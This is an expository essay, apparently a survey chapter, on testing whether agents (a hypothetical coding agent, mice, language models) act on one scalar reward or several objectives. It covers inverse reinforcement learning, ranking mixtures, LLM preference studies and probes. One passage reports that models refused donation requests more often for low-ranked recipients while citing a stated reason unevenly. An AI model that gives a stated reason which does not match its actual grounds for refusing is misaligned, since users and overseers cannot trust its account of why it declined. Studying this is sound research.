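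Take an agent with two actions. The first pays one unit of correctness and no speed, written (1, 0), and the second pays (0, 1). If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected payoffs are p and 1 − p. An agent that wants the smaller of its two expected totals to be as large as possible will choose p = ½. A scalar reward gives the actions values r₁ and r₂, so the policy is worth

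p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂.

If r₁ is larger, the best choice is p = 1, and if r₂ is larger, it is p = 0. If they are equal, every p is equally good. Therefore, no scalar reward makes the even mixture the only best policy.

An indifferent agent that tosses a coin would also split its choices evenly, so an even split alone doesn't show that an agent is balancing two objectives. The observer can tell the two agents apart by doubling the second action's payoff to (0, 2). The balancing agent now needs p = 2(1 − p), so p rises to ⅔ and it takes the improved action less often than before. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a precision of 1, which values a unit of speed and a unit of correctness equally, would take the improved action 73% of the time.

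A *lexicographic* agent looks at correctness first and uses speed only to break ties. This sounds like the clearest case for two objectives, but one scale can reproduce its ranking of any finite list of options. The observer writes the options in order, gives the worst one 1 point, the next 2, and so on, with ties getting the same number. If correctness comes in whole points and speeds differ by at most 5, a weighted sum also works:

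U = 6 × correctness + speed.

A single point of correctness then always outweighs any difference in speed.

The scale no longer works when the agent can also choose among lotteries. Suppose one option offers 5 extra points of speed and another offers a chance ε of one extra point of correctness. A lexicographic agent takes the second option however small ε is. A weighted sum gives the same choice only if the weight on correctness is greater than 5/ε, and no finite weight is large enough for every ε. This is why Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers policies that randomise, excludes lexicographic agents in general. In practice, the observer tests only finitely many lotteries, so if the smallest ε tested is one in a thousand, any weight above 5,000 fits the observed choices perfectly.

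Skalse and Abate require the scalar reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one, because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. That requirement is sensible for designers, but an observer needs it only where differences in ranking would change what the agent does, perhaps because its best policy becomes unavailable.

### The argument over scalar reward

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a scalar reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote them in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) as saying that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors preferred scalar reward to methods designed for several objectives because they thought solutions to special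 cases usually don't generalise.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose three ways of doing a job score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for correctness and speed. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no such weights select the compromise, even though neither extreme beats it on both measures.

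That is a good objection to weighted sums, but it is weaker against scalar rewards in general, because an agent that maximizes a single number, the lower of the two scores on each job, would choose the compromise. An agent that cares only about its average scores over many jobs would do better by alternating between the extremes, which averages (5, 5). If the coding agent keeps choosing the compromise, the observer learns that it cares about balance within each job.

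Silver and his co-authors have a weaker case when it comes to risk. Suppose an agent prefers a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. In a single choice, a reward function can express this by making the eleventh point worth less than the first. But Skalse and Abate show that a scalar Markov reward can't in general express this caution when the total builds up over many steps, because the value of the next point would depend on how many the agent already has, which the state may not record.

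Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments concern how minds work and how to build them. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which matter on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait. An agent that learns about speed and correctness separately can adapt almost at once if its owner stops caring about speed, but one that has only seen a combined score may have to learn again. These are reasons to expect some systems to keep several rewards apart. A single reward might still describe those systems' behaviour, because its value could depend on how hungry the animal is or what the owner has said.

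Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what preferences must be like for this to hold. It considers preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that lead to different histories. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may differ from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

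| Axiom | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two lotteries or counts them as equally good | Leaving the tests unranked against both the neat and the rough patch |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tests to patch, patch to asking, and asking to tests |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their order | Maximising the smaller of two expected totals |
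| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting any chance of more correctness above any amount of speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, but not reverse it | Wanting to test exactly one of two jobs |

Completeness restricts what can count as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals with values that can't be compared. Independence is also more restrictive than it looks. Suppose the coding agent wants to work as fast as possible while keeping its expected failure rate at or below 10%. It prefers a method with a speed of 3 and a failure rate of 10% to one with a speed of 8 and a failure rate of 12%. If each method is mixed evenly with a third one that has a speed of 1 and never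 fails, the failure rates become 5% and 6%. Both are within the limit, so the agent now prefers the mixture that includes the faster method. Independence forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms still fit a scalar reward, but that reward may have to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. In the XOR task, an agent that has tested the front end prefers to patch the back end, and one that has patched the front end prefers to test the back end. The first step reverses the agent's preference between the two back-end actions, so no Markov reward fits unless the state includes that step.

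*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which uses a closely related set of axioms, warns anyone inferring rewards from behaviour that a reward function may describe an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy the axioms. But Bowling and colleagues, responding to evidence that people violate the classical axioms, point out that a goal is different from the behaviour that pursues it. The coding agent's cycle may therefore come from a faulty planner while its goal satisfies all five axioms.

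### Fit, prediction and computation

People who disagree about scalar objectives are often answering different questions. One question is whether any scalar reward fits the observed behaviour. Some scalar reward nearly always does if the observer can describe the state in enough detail, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that one scalar objective is enough. A failure to fit is more informative, but it shows only that no scalar reward fits under the state description and planner the observer assumed.

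Predicting new choices is a harder test of the fitted reward. Suppose the observer fits a reward to the coding agent's ordinary work, then makes the patch more attractive in steps, doubles the payoff of one of two balanced actions, and records which pairs of jobs the agent tests across sessions. If the reward predicts the results, the observer should keep it, even if the agent writes that it feels torn between speed and correctness. If it predicts them poorly, the observer should check for missing features of the state and for a better model of the agent's mistakes before adding a second objective.

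Whether a scalar objective predicts an agent's choices well enough also depends on the range of cases. A lexicographic agent and one with a very large weight on correctness will make the same choice in every test with moderate probabilities. They choose differently only when the chance of extra correctness is tiny and the gain in speed is large. If that choice never arises in the payments service, both descriptions predict the same behavior there.

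The last question is whether the system itself computes a single score, and its behaviour can be misleading. Once they adopt Wentworth and Lorell's contract, two committee members with different utilities act as one maximiser. Conversely, an agent with a single internal score can look as though it has incomplete preferences if its estimates of some options are very noisy. Wentworth suggested in his first post that a future AI working out a person's preferences from a brain scan would more likely find several optimisers negotiating than a single optimiser. This is a conjecture about the mechanism behind the choices. His theorem about committees doesn't directly support it, because the theorem shows only that a committee can represent the choices.

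Quick adaptation to a new goal isn't decisive either. If someone tells the coding agent that speed doesn't matter today and it immediately starts running the tests, it may have separate estimates of speed and correctness, or it may just as easily have one score that takes the instruction as an input. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the system, for example by finding a signal that rises with speed and suppressing it. If the agent then ignored speed but still responded normally to correctness, that would suggest it represents the two separately at some stage. It could still add them into one score later, so researchers would also need to examine the point where it chooses.

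An observer who rejects a scalar Markov reward still has to choose a replacement. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including several rewards at once, rewards that depend on a limited memory of the past, and logical rules about what must always or eventually happen. Many of these can express some objectives that others can't. The most expressive ones can describe everything the less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. A further drawback for an observer is that they can fit almost any behaviour. If the coding agent always tests exactly one of each pair of jobs, a reward with a one-step memory is a better first replacement than a long list of objectives. If the agent takes an action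 less often after that action's payoff improves, two rewards with a rule for balancing them are the more natural choice.

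## Fitting several objectives and choosing their number

Suppose the coding agent's cycle has survived every check so far, and no single reward function with a plausible model of mistakes predicts its choices. The observer can then try a *mixture model*, in which the agent draws one of several hidden rankings for each choice, with fixed probabilities. The earlier example used three rankings, each a third of the time:

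- tests, patch, ask
- patch, ask, tests
- ask, tests, patch

Each option then beats the next two times in three, in a circle.

No mixture of strict rankings can produce a stronger cycle than this. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the rates at which a mixture follows the three preferences can't add up to more than 200%. If the agent followed each preference 70% of the time, the total would be 210%, and no mixture would fit, however many rankings it contained. The observer would then have to suppose that the menu affects which ranking the agent uses.

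If the agent follows each preference exactly two thirds of the time, the three rankings above are the only mixture that fits. A weaker cycle has more than one possible explanation. If the agent follows each preference 60% of the time, it might use these three rankings 27% of the time each and their reversals 7% of the time each, or it might use only the three rankings and choose at random in 40% of its choices.

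With Boltzmann errors, even two rankings can produce a weak cycle. Suppose the agent ranks the tests first, the patch second and asking third 40% of the time, with adjacent options 3 units of value apart. The other 60% of the time it uses the reverse order, with adjacent options 1.3 units apart. At a precision of 1, it chooses the tests over the patch 51% of the time, the patch over asking 51% of the time, and asking over the tests 56% of the time. The number of rankings an observer finds therefore depends on the kind of noise they assume.

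### Why enough rankings explain anything

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study a simpler problem without noise or probabilities. Their agent makes one definite choice from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains its behaviour if every choice is the best in its menu according to at least one of them. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. (Perhaps a restaurant that serves frog's legs can be trusted with a steak.)

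With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. The proof uses an option that the agent doesn't pick from the full menu, such as asking. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and asking second. When the agent picks something other than asking, the ranking headed by its choice explains it. When the agent picks asking, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option explains the choice, because asking is the best of what is left.

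If the coding agent chooses in a cycle and picks the tests from the full menu, two rankings, tests > ask > patch and patch > ask > tests, explain all its choices. The mixture needed three because it draws a ranking without regard to the menu, whereas here the observer assigns a ranking to each menu after seeing the choice. Three options allow 24 patterns of choice, and some pair of rankings explains each one. We therefore learn nothing about the agent from finding that two rankings fit its choices in this way, since they would fit whatever it chose.

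Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved much, since the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero as N grows. Finding that a few rankings explain the choices is therefore informative when there are many options, especially if a simple rule determines when each ranking applies. For example, the coding agent might take the most reliable option unless it is too slow, in which case it takes the fastest. If it can run partial tests or ship a patch, it runs the partial tests. If it can also run the full tests, those are the most reliable option but too slow, so it ships the patch. Two rankings and a time limit explain these choices and also predict what the agent does when offered other slow options.

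A small change to the rule removes the need for a second ranking. Suppose the agent takes the fastest option only when no option is reliable enough, and otherwise takes the most reliable one. Its choices then fit a single ranking that puts the sufficiently reliable options first, in order of reliability, and then the rest, in order of speed.

Counting rankings can also make simple behaviour look complicated. An agent that always takes the second-best option follows a one-line rule, but explaining its choices among 1,000 options takes ten rankings. Kalai and colleagues accept that their measure is crude and call for work on more structured explanations.

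Finding the smallest number of rankings that explains the choices can also be hard. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) proves that the problem is *NP-complete* when the observer has seen an arbitrary collection of menus and the choices follow no known pattern. Checking a proposed set of rankings is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds the smallest set in a reasonable time. The hard part is sorting the choices into groups that can each be explained by a single ranking. The problem gets easier, relative to the amount of data, if the observer has seen a definite choice from every menu, but 20 options make more than a million menus. These results concern the worst case, and an observer with a dozen options may well find the smallest set. With more options, they usually have to accept an approximate answer.

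Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2007) proposed a more restrictive theory, which Apesteguia and Ballester describe. The agent applies several criteria, or rationales, in a fixed order, each removing options from those the previous one left. Suppose the coding agent first rejects asking whenever it could ship a patch, then prefers the tests to the patch and asking to the tests. Its pairwise choices form the familiar cycle, but from the full menu it must choose the tests, because the first criterion eliminates asking and the second eliminates the patch.

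Observed choices can refute this theory. Suppose an agent picks the tests over the patch and the tests over asking, but ships the patch when all three are available. The first criterion that separates the tests from the patch must favour the tests, and the same holds for asking. Neither alternative can therefore eliminate the tests from the full menu, so no sequence of criteria, however long, produces this behaviour. Two rankings can easily explain it if the observer is free to choose which ranking applies to each menu.

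### Several reward functions in one record

Rankings explain single choices. To explain sequences of actions, researchers use *multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers several reward functions and a hidden variable that says which one is active at each step. (They call each objective an "intention".)

The usual method starts with rough guesses about the reward functions. For each of the agent's actions, the observer calculates how likely each function is to have been active. The observer then refits each function, giving more weight to the actions it probably produced, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

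Suppose the current guess is that the coding agent pursues correctness half the time and speed half the time, and that it runs the tests in 90% of cases when pursuing correctness and 20% when pursuing speed. When it runs the tests, the chance that it was pursuing correctness is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. When it ships a patch, the chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. When the observer refits the correctness reward, each test run therefore counts as 0.82 of an observation and each patch as 0.11. The procedure can settle on a poor answer, so the observer should run it from several starting points.

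The calculation changes if the agent keeps one objective for a whole session. In that case, three test runs followed by a patch make it 92% likely that the agent was pursuing correctness throughout, in which case the patch was a mistake. The observer therefore needs to decide when the objective can change. The main possibilities produce different patterns in the coding agent's log.

| When the objective can change | What the log should look like |
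|---|---|
| Between sessions only | One objective fits all the choices in a session, but sessions conflict with each other |
| At every choice, independently | Conflicts appear anywhere, and the objective behind one choice doesn't help predict the next |
| By *Markov switching*, where only the current objective affects what comes next | Runs of choices that fit one objective, with the same chance of a switch however long the run has lasted |
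| In response to context | Runs that end after particular events, such as several failed builds |

In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) assume that each recorded sequence has one objective, and they infer how many objectives there are. A sequence can start a new objective or join an existing one, and it is more likely to join one that already has many sequences. With M sequences, the initial chance of starting a new objective is α/(M − 1 + α), which is about 2% for 48 sequences and α = 1. In simulated grids with one to six true objectives, fixing the number at two or five led to worse imitation when that number was wrong. The method avoids fixing the number, but users must choose α instead. The inferred number rose with α, and results were best with α between 0.5 and 1.

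*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses Markov switching and applies it to mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which supplied water. For thirsty mice, two objectives gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. One was to reach the water and the other was to return to the entrance, and the mice gradually shifted from the first to the second. Mice that had plenty to drink explored first and then went back to the entrance.

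Zhu and colleagues compared their method with one that models the agent's reward as a blend of several goals whose weights change smoothly. Their method predicted the mice's behavior better, and they conclude that animals switch between objectives in steps. But the better predictions may not be due to switching, because the two methods also infer rewards differently. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method performed better even when both methods used a single objective, which left no room for switching.

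### Switching that depends on context

Markov switching has no memory, so it can't represent an agent that gives up after its third setback. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which replaces Markov switching with a small recurrent neural network. The network takes the sequence of states and actions and outputs a probability for each objective. An earlier method, SWIRL, handles history by treating each combination of recent locations as a separate state, so a history of just two locations in the 127-location maze requires 16,129 states.

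Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent that heads for a goal but can give up. Its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points each time it meets a barrier, up to 90%, and resets after a switch. PRISM predicted this agent best, and the Markov method came second by a small margin. PRISM also had the lowest error in recovering the giving-up objective, at 5.60 compared with 6.12 for the Markov method and 6.74 for a single reward function. For the original goal, the single reward function had the lowest error, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM did best on both.

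On the maze data, PRISM with three objectives reached a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on parts of the recordings it hadn't been fitted to, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. At those values, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%. The three objectives were seeking water, returning to the entrance and exploring.

This comparison has a problem, because the network's input at each step of the maze experiment includes the action the mouse took. If Sheng and colleagues scored the held-out behaviour with the same inputs, the input already included information about the choices being predicted. In the extreme case, if one objective always runs the tests and another always ships the patch, a network that receives the action as input can select the matching objective and "predict" every choice perfectly.

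This could also explain why adding objectives kept improving the score. On recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely, the log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one objective to −1.81 with two and −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. Sheng and colleagues chose four objectives because the segments became too short to name with more than four. The four were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and staying nearly idle.

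But a person who wants to move a cup from the table to the sink will approach it, grasp it and carry it. One reward for getting the cup into the sink could produce all three behaviours, as long as the state records where the cup is and whether the person is holding it. The same goes for the mice if the state records how thirsty they are. A coding agent that reads the code, edits it and then runs the tests needn't have three objectives either. PRISM may be good at dividing behaviour into recognisable parts without showing that the agent has a separate objective for each part.

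### Several rankings in language models

Chawla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about language models. The seven models they tested nearly always failed the test, described earlier, of whether choices fit a single noisy ranking. The models faced four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks asked for opinions on which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The other two had correct answers and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

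Chawla and colleagues simulated the choices a single noisy ranking would produce. They scored each item by its average win rate, found the rising curve that best predicts an item's chance of beating another from the gap between their scores, and drew 1,000 sets of choices from that curve. The curve can have any rising shape, but the method uses average win rates in place of the items' true values. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works best when the items are close in value.

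Next, they fitted a mixture model in which the chance of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))],

where the sum runs over up to five rankings. Here π_k is how often the model uses ranking k, θ_ik is the value of item i in that ranking, and α_k is how often the model tosses a coin instead of following it. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because models often decline to take a side in hard moral cases and may say that they are choosing at random.

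They report an *effective* number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Three rankings used equally count as 3, while two rankings used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6† | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
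| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5† | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8† | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0† |

(† The fitting procedure did not converge well.)

The method found clearly more than one ranking in 19 of the 28 cases. On the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues compared the models with people's votes from an earlier survey. These votes split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the largest human one. Pooled rankings can hide differences between models, since some pairs agreed overall even though some of their component rankings conflicted.

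These rankings may reflect competing values or confusion about facts. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but the factual tasks also produced several rankings in eight of fourteen cases, and a city's population isn't a matter of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items *structured confusion*. If this confusion can produce a mixture of rankings, the number of rankings alone can't show that a model has several objectives. The coding agent might likewise have two conflicting beliefs about how reliable its tests are.

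To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues removed a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted both the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and predicted the missing pairs. The mixture did at least as well as the single ranking in most cases. It helped most on half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. They attribute the small gains to the models having close to one ranking on those tasks. But their own counts are well above one for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities, so finding several rankings didn't reliably mean better predictions.

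The number of rankings also doesn't track the violations that the mixture is meant to explain. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess violations of any model on half-lives, but the method found only one ranking there. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and larger violations than GPT-OSS 20B, which had almost four. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore be causing at least some of the violations.

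Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from *correlated noise*, meaning errors that move together across options. For example, if the coding agent overestimates how fragile a repository is, it will overvalue both the tests and asking. Its errors then largely cancel when it compares those two, but not when it compares either with the patch, so some of its choices are much more reliable than others. This uneven reliability can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when the agent has only one ranking.

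A persistent cycle is better evidence that a system has several rankings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the system picks the option with the higher average value more often than not, however strongly the errors are correlated, so its majority choices can't form a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the runaway-car example do form one, but the study's main statistic also counts milder violations, which correlated noise can explain.

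### Choosing the number

An observer should start with one ranking and add another only if it improves predictions for pairs left out of the fitting. Holding out some repetitions of every pair isn't enough, because a table of past choice frequencies would also predict those well.

Fitting several objectives needs more than three options. If the AI chooses the tests over the patch two times in three, and the patch over asking two times in three, the observer can conclude only that it chooses asking over the tests at most two times in three. Adding options such as partial tests, a second patch and a review by another model lets the observer test what the rankings predict. Twelve options make 66 pairs, while three rankings with their weights have only 35 free numbers. Chawla and colleagues had 1,225 pairs and at most 254 free numbers.

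The observer can also penalise complexity directly. The *Bayesian information criterion*, which Zhu and colleagues used, is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is how many numbers the model fits, n is how many choices there are, and L is the likelihood. Lower is better. With twelve options and 100 choices per pair, a second ranking adds eleven gaps in value and one weight, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 53 to be worth including. The criterion doesn't always give a clear answer. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where mice chose between two water spouts, it allowed either two or three objectives, and they took three because these made more biological sense. That is a reasonable tie-breaker but weak evidence, since people can find a name for almost any pattern.

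Next, the observer should test the method on invented data where they know the answer. When Chawla and colleagues did this, the method recovered the planted rankings well when there were only a few, but did worse when there were five, when the rankings were similar, and when there was a lot of coin-tossing. The counts of 4.9 in the table are therefore among the least reliable, especially as the method couldn't return more than five.

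Their simulated data always came from the mixture model. When the data contained only one ranking, the method recovered it almost perfectly, but the errors around that ranking were of the kind the method assumes. The observer should also simulate an agent with one ranking and unequal or correlated errors, and fit the mixture to its choices. If the method finds three rankings in that agent too, then finding three in the coding agent is little evidence that it has three.

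Finally, the rankings should stay the same when the wording changes. Chawla and colleagues repeated their transitivity test within each wording, but they pooled all the wordings to get the mixture counts. Half of those wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. GPT-OSS 20B's effective count of 2.0 on jokes is consistent with one ranking as a comedian and another without the role. The study doesn't show that this happened, but fitting the mixture separately to each wording would show whether it did. For the coding agent, the same rankings should appear with similar weights in each wording and in each half of the data.

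If two models with different numbers of objectives predict about equally well, the observer should keep the one with fewer. If the model with more objectives predicts better but its rankings change with the wording, it is useful for forecasting, but the observer has no good reason to call those rankings objectives.

### Taking turns or trading off

In all these models, a single objective controls each choice, though it can differ from one choice to the next. But an agent can also weigh several objectives within the same choice. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale. With 10,000 candidates, it takes more than 9,400 rankings to explain this behavior if only one ranking controls each choice. A simpler explanation is that the voter balances two opposed rankings every time.

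The observer can tell the two apart by offering a compromise. Suppose the full tests score 10 for correctness and 0 for speed, the patch scores 0 and 10, and the compromise, running only the tests for the changed file, scores 6 and 6. An agent that adds the two scores with equal weights values the compromise at 12 and the others at 10, so it usually picks the compromise. An agent that follows correctness half the time and speed half the time never picks the compromise when all three options are available, because one of the other two always scores higher on whichever objective it is following.

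Choices between only two options would not reveal this. When the agent alternates between correctness and speed, it chooses the compromise over the patch when pursuing correctness and over the full tests when pursuing speed, so it picks each option in every pair half the time. An observer who saw only these choices would conclude that the agent was indifferent and expect it to choose the compromise a third of the time when offered all three options.

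## Checking an inferred objective against new evidence

By now the observer has tried many explanations of the coding agent's choices, with different features, planners and numbers of rankings. The one that remains may fit those choices partly by luck. If twenty worthless explanations each have a 5% chance of fitting well by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The observer can avoid this problem by writing down what each explanation predicts, then collecting new evidence to test those predictions.

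Predicting more choices of the same kind is the weakest check. Predicting what the system does in a new environment is stronger, changing the reward for one objective is stronger still, and looking inside the system is stronger than that. The hardest test is to recover an objective that somebody planted, which checks the method rather than one result.

### Predicting unseen choices

Zhou and Ackerman held back some of each model's choices and used a ranking only if it predicted at least 85% of them. All 28 rankings passed, with accuracies from 89% to 100%. This check is a useful first filter, because a ranking that can't predict more answers to the same kind of question isn't worth testing further.

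Correctly predicting held-out choices doesn't show much about whether an inferred objective is right, since anything that distorted the choices used for fitting will distort the held-out ones too. Suppose the coding agent always picks the option with the longer description. Its choices form a perfectly consistent ranking, which also predicts the held-out choices. But the ranking fails to predict what the agent does when it has to fix a bug and isn't given descriptions of its options.

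### Predicting conduct in a changed environment

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed providers. Each model was asked which of two possible donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. In separate queries, a user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

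The refusals are better evidence than these numbers, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models explained 96–99% of their refusals for the top quarter of recipients by saying that giving is a personal decision, but gave that reason for only 51–61% of their refusals for the bottom quarter.

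Abels and colleagues tested a bigger change, from answering questions about preferences to playing games with a partner. They predicted only the final round of each game, which has no later decisions to plan for, so a wrong assumption about how far ahead the models look couldn't affect the prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model ended up with. The errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model. Either the models' preferences or their way of making mistakes changed between the questions and the games.

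### Changing what one objective pays

A new environment usually changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the agent. The earlier test with the "task complete" message changes only the message's timing. If the coding agent ships the patch just as often when the message is delayed, it isn't shipping the patch to get the message.

Zhou and Ackerman did the same in their writing competition, where only the promised outcome changed. Work that a model did for an outcome it ranked high won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so any average effect in these tasks is small. The promised outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model to do well had a reliable effect in 25 of them. A wider gap between the two outcomes made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing an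 essay.

Slama and colleagues also promised donations for correct answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. Two models did slightly better when the money went to a recipient they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. Even in the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%.

The experiments found no significant effect on tasks that required using tools or breaking into practice computer systems, but they couldn't have detected an effect that small. The security tasks had 400 attempts for preferred recipients and 400 for non-preferred ones. If about half the attempts succeed, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

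*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that how long models persist in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the donation. This could be consistent with the other results if preferences affect whether a model starts or continues a task more than how well it performs.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may override the models' preferences, or the rankings may be learned associations that never worked as goals. A model may also not believe that anyone will pay.

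### Four interventions on the coding agent

The table gives the prediction of each of the five explanations from the first section under four interventions. The observer can

- repeat the same prompt in 200 fresh copies of the same job,
- remove the immediate reward, by showing "task complete" at the same time whatever the agent does,
- offer commitment, through a setting that blocks untested code but adds a short delay,
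- change a context cue, such as the name of the software around the model, while keeping the job the same.

| Explanation | Repeat the same prompt | Remove the immediate reward | Offer commitment | Change the context cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objective, pursued with mistakes | Usually the same choice, with slips at a steady rate | No change, unless the mistake is short-sightedness | Pays no more than it expects to lose through slips | Same ranking, perhaps with more or fewer slips |
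| One objective, options described too coarsely | The same choice almost every time | No change, unless the message is the detail the observer missed | Refuses if the patch may turn out to be the better option | No change, unless the cue says something about the options |
| One objective, weights that shift as rewards get near | The same choice at the same delay, apart from slips | Runs the tests more often | Pays if it foresees the shift | No change at the same delay |
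| Several objectives, drawn at random | Splits in steady proportions, with the same cycle across the three pairs | Changes only the choices made under an objective that values the message | Pays in some runs, depending on which ranking it draws | The same rankings, perhaps in new proportions |
| No stable objective | May look perfectly consistent | Changes no more than after any irrelevant edit | Depends on how the offer is worded | Changes a lot, and no ranking carries over |

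No single column separates all five explanations. If 200 copies of the same prompt split two to one, that is good evidence against a coarse description, because no hidden difference between the jobs can explain the split. But an agent with no stable objective may still choose consistently when the prompt is repeated. Suppose it ships the patch in 98% of the copies, then runs the tests in 95% when only the name of the software changes. The first result looks like a firm preference, but the second shows that the choice depended on the name.

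A short-sighted agent and a present-biased agent will both run the tests more often when the immediate reward is gone. The observer can tell them apart by asking for a binding choice several steps in advance. The short-sighted agent sees only one step ahead, so it can't tell what either option leads to and chooses each about half the time, whereas the present-biased agent chooses the tests.

### Looking inside the model

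Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what anyone can learn from behaviour alone, the next check is to look for something in the model that scores its options. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. Then they recorded the model's internal activity as it finished reading a task, as a long list of numbers x, and looked for weights w that made

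w·x + b

as close as possible to the task's utility, where b is a constant. This is called a *linear probe*. On new tasks, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe fitted to a separate model's representation of the same text did worse, so the wording of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

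A signal can predict a choice without affecting it. To test for an effect, Gilg and colleagues added the weights w to Gemma's activity while it read one task and subtracted them while it read the other. As they moved from strongly suppressing a task to strongly boosting it, Gemma went from choosing it about 1% of the time to about 99%. Using a random list of numbers of the same size had no effect. The probe's weights had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better.

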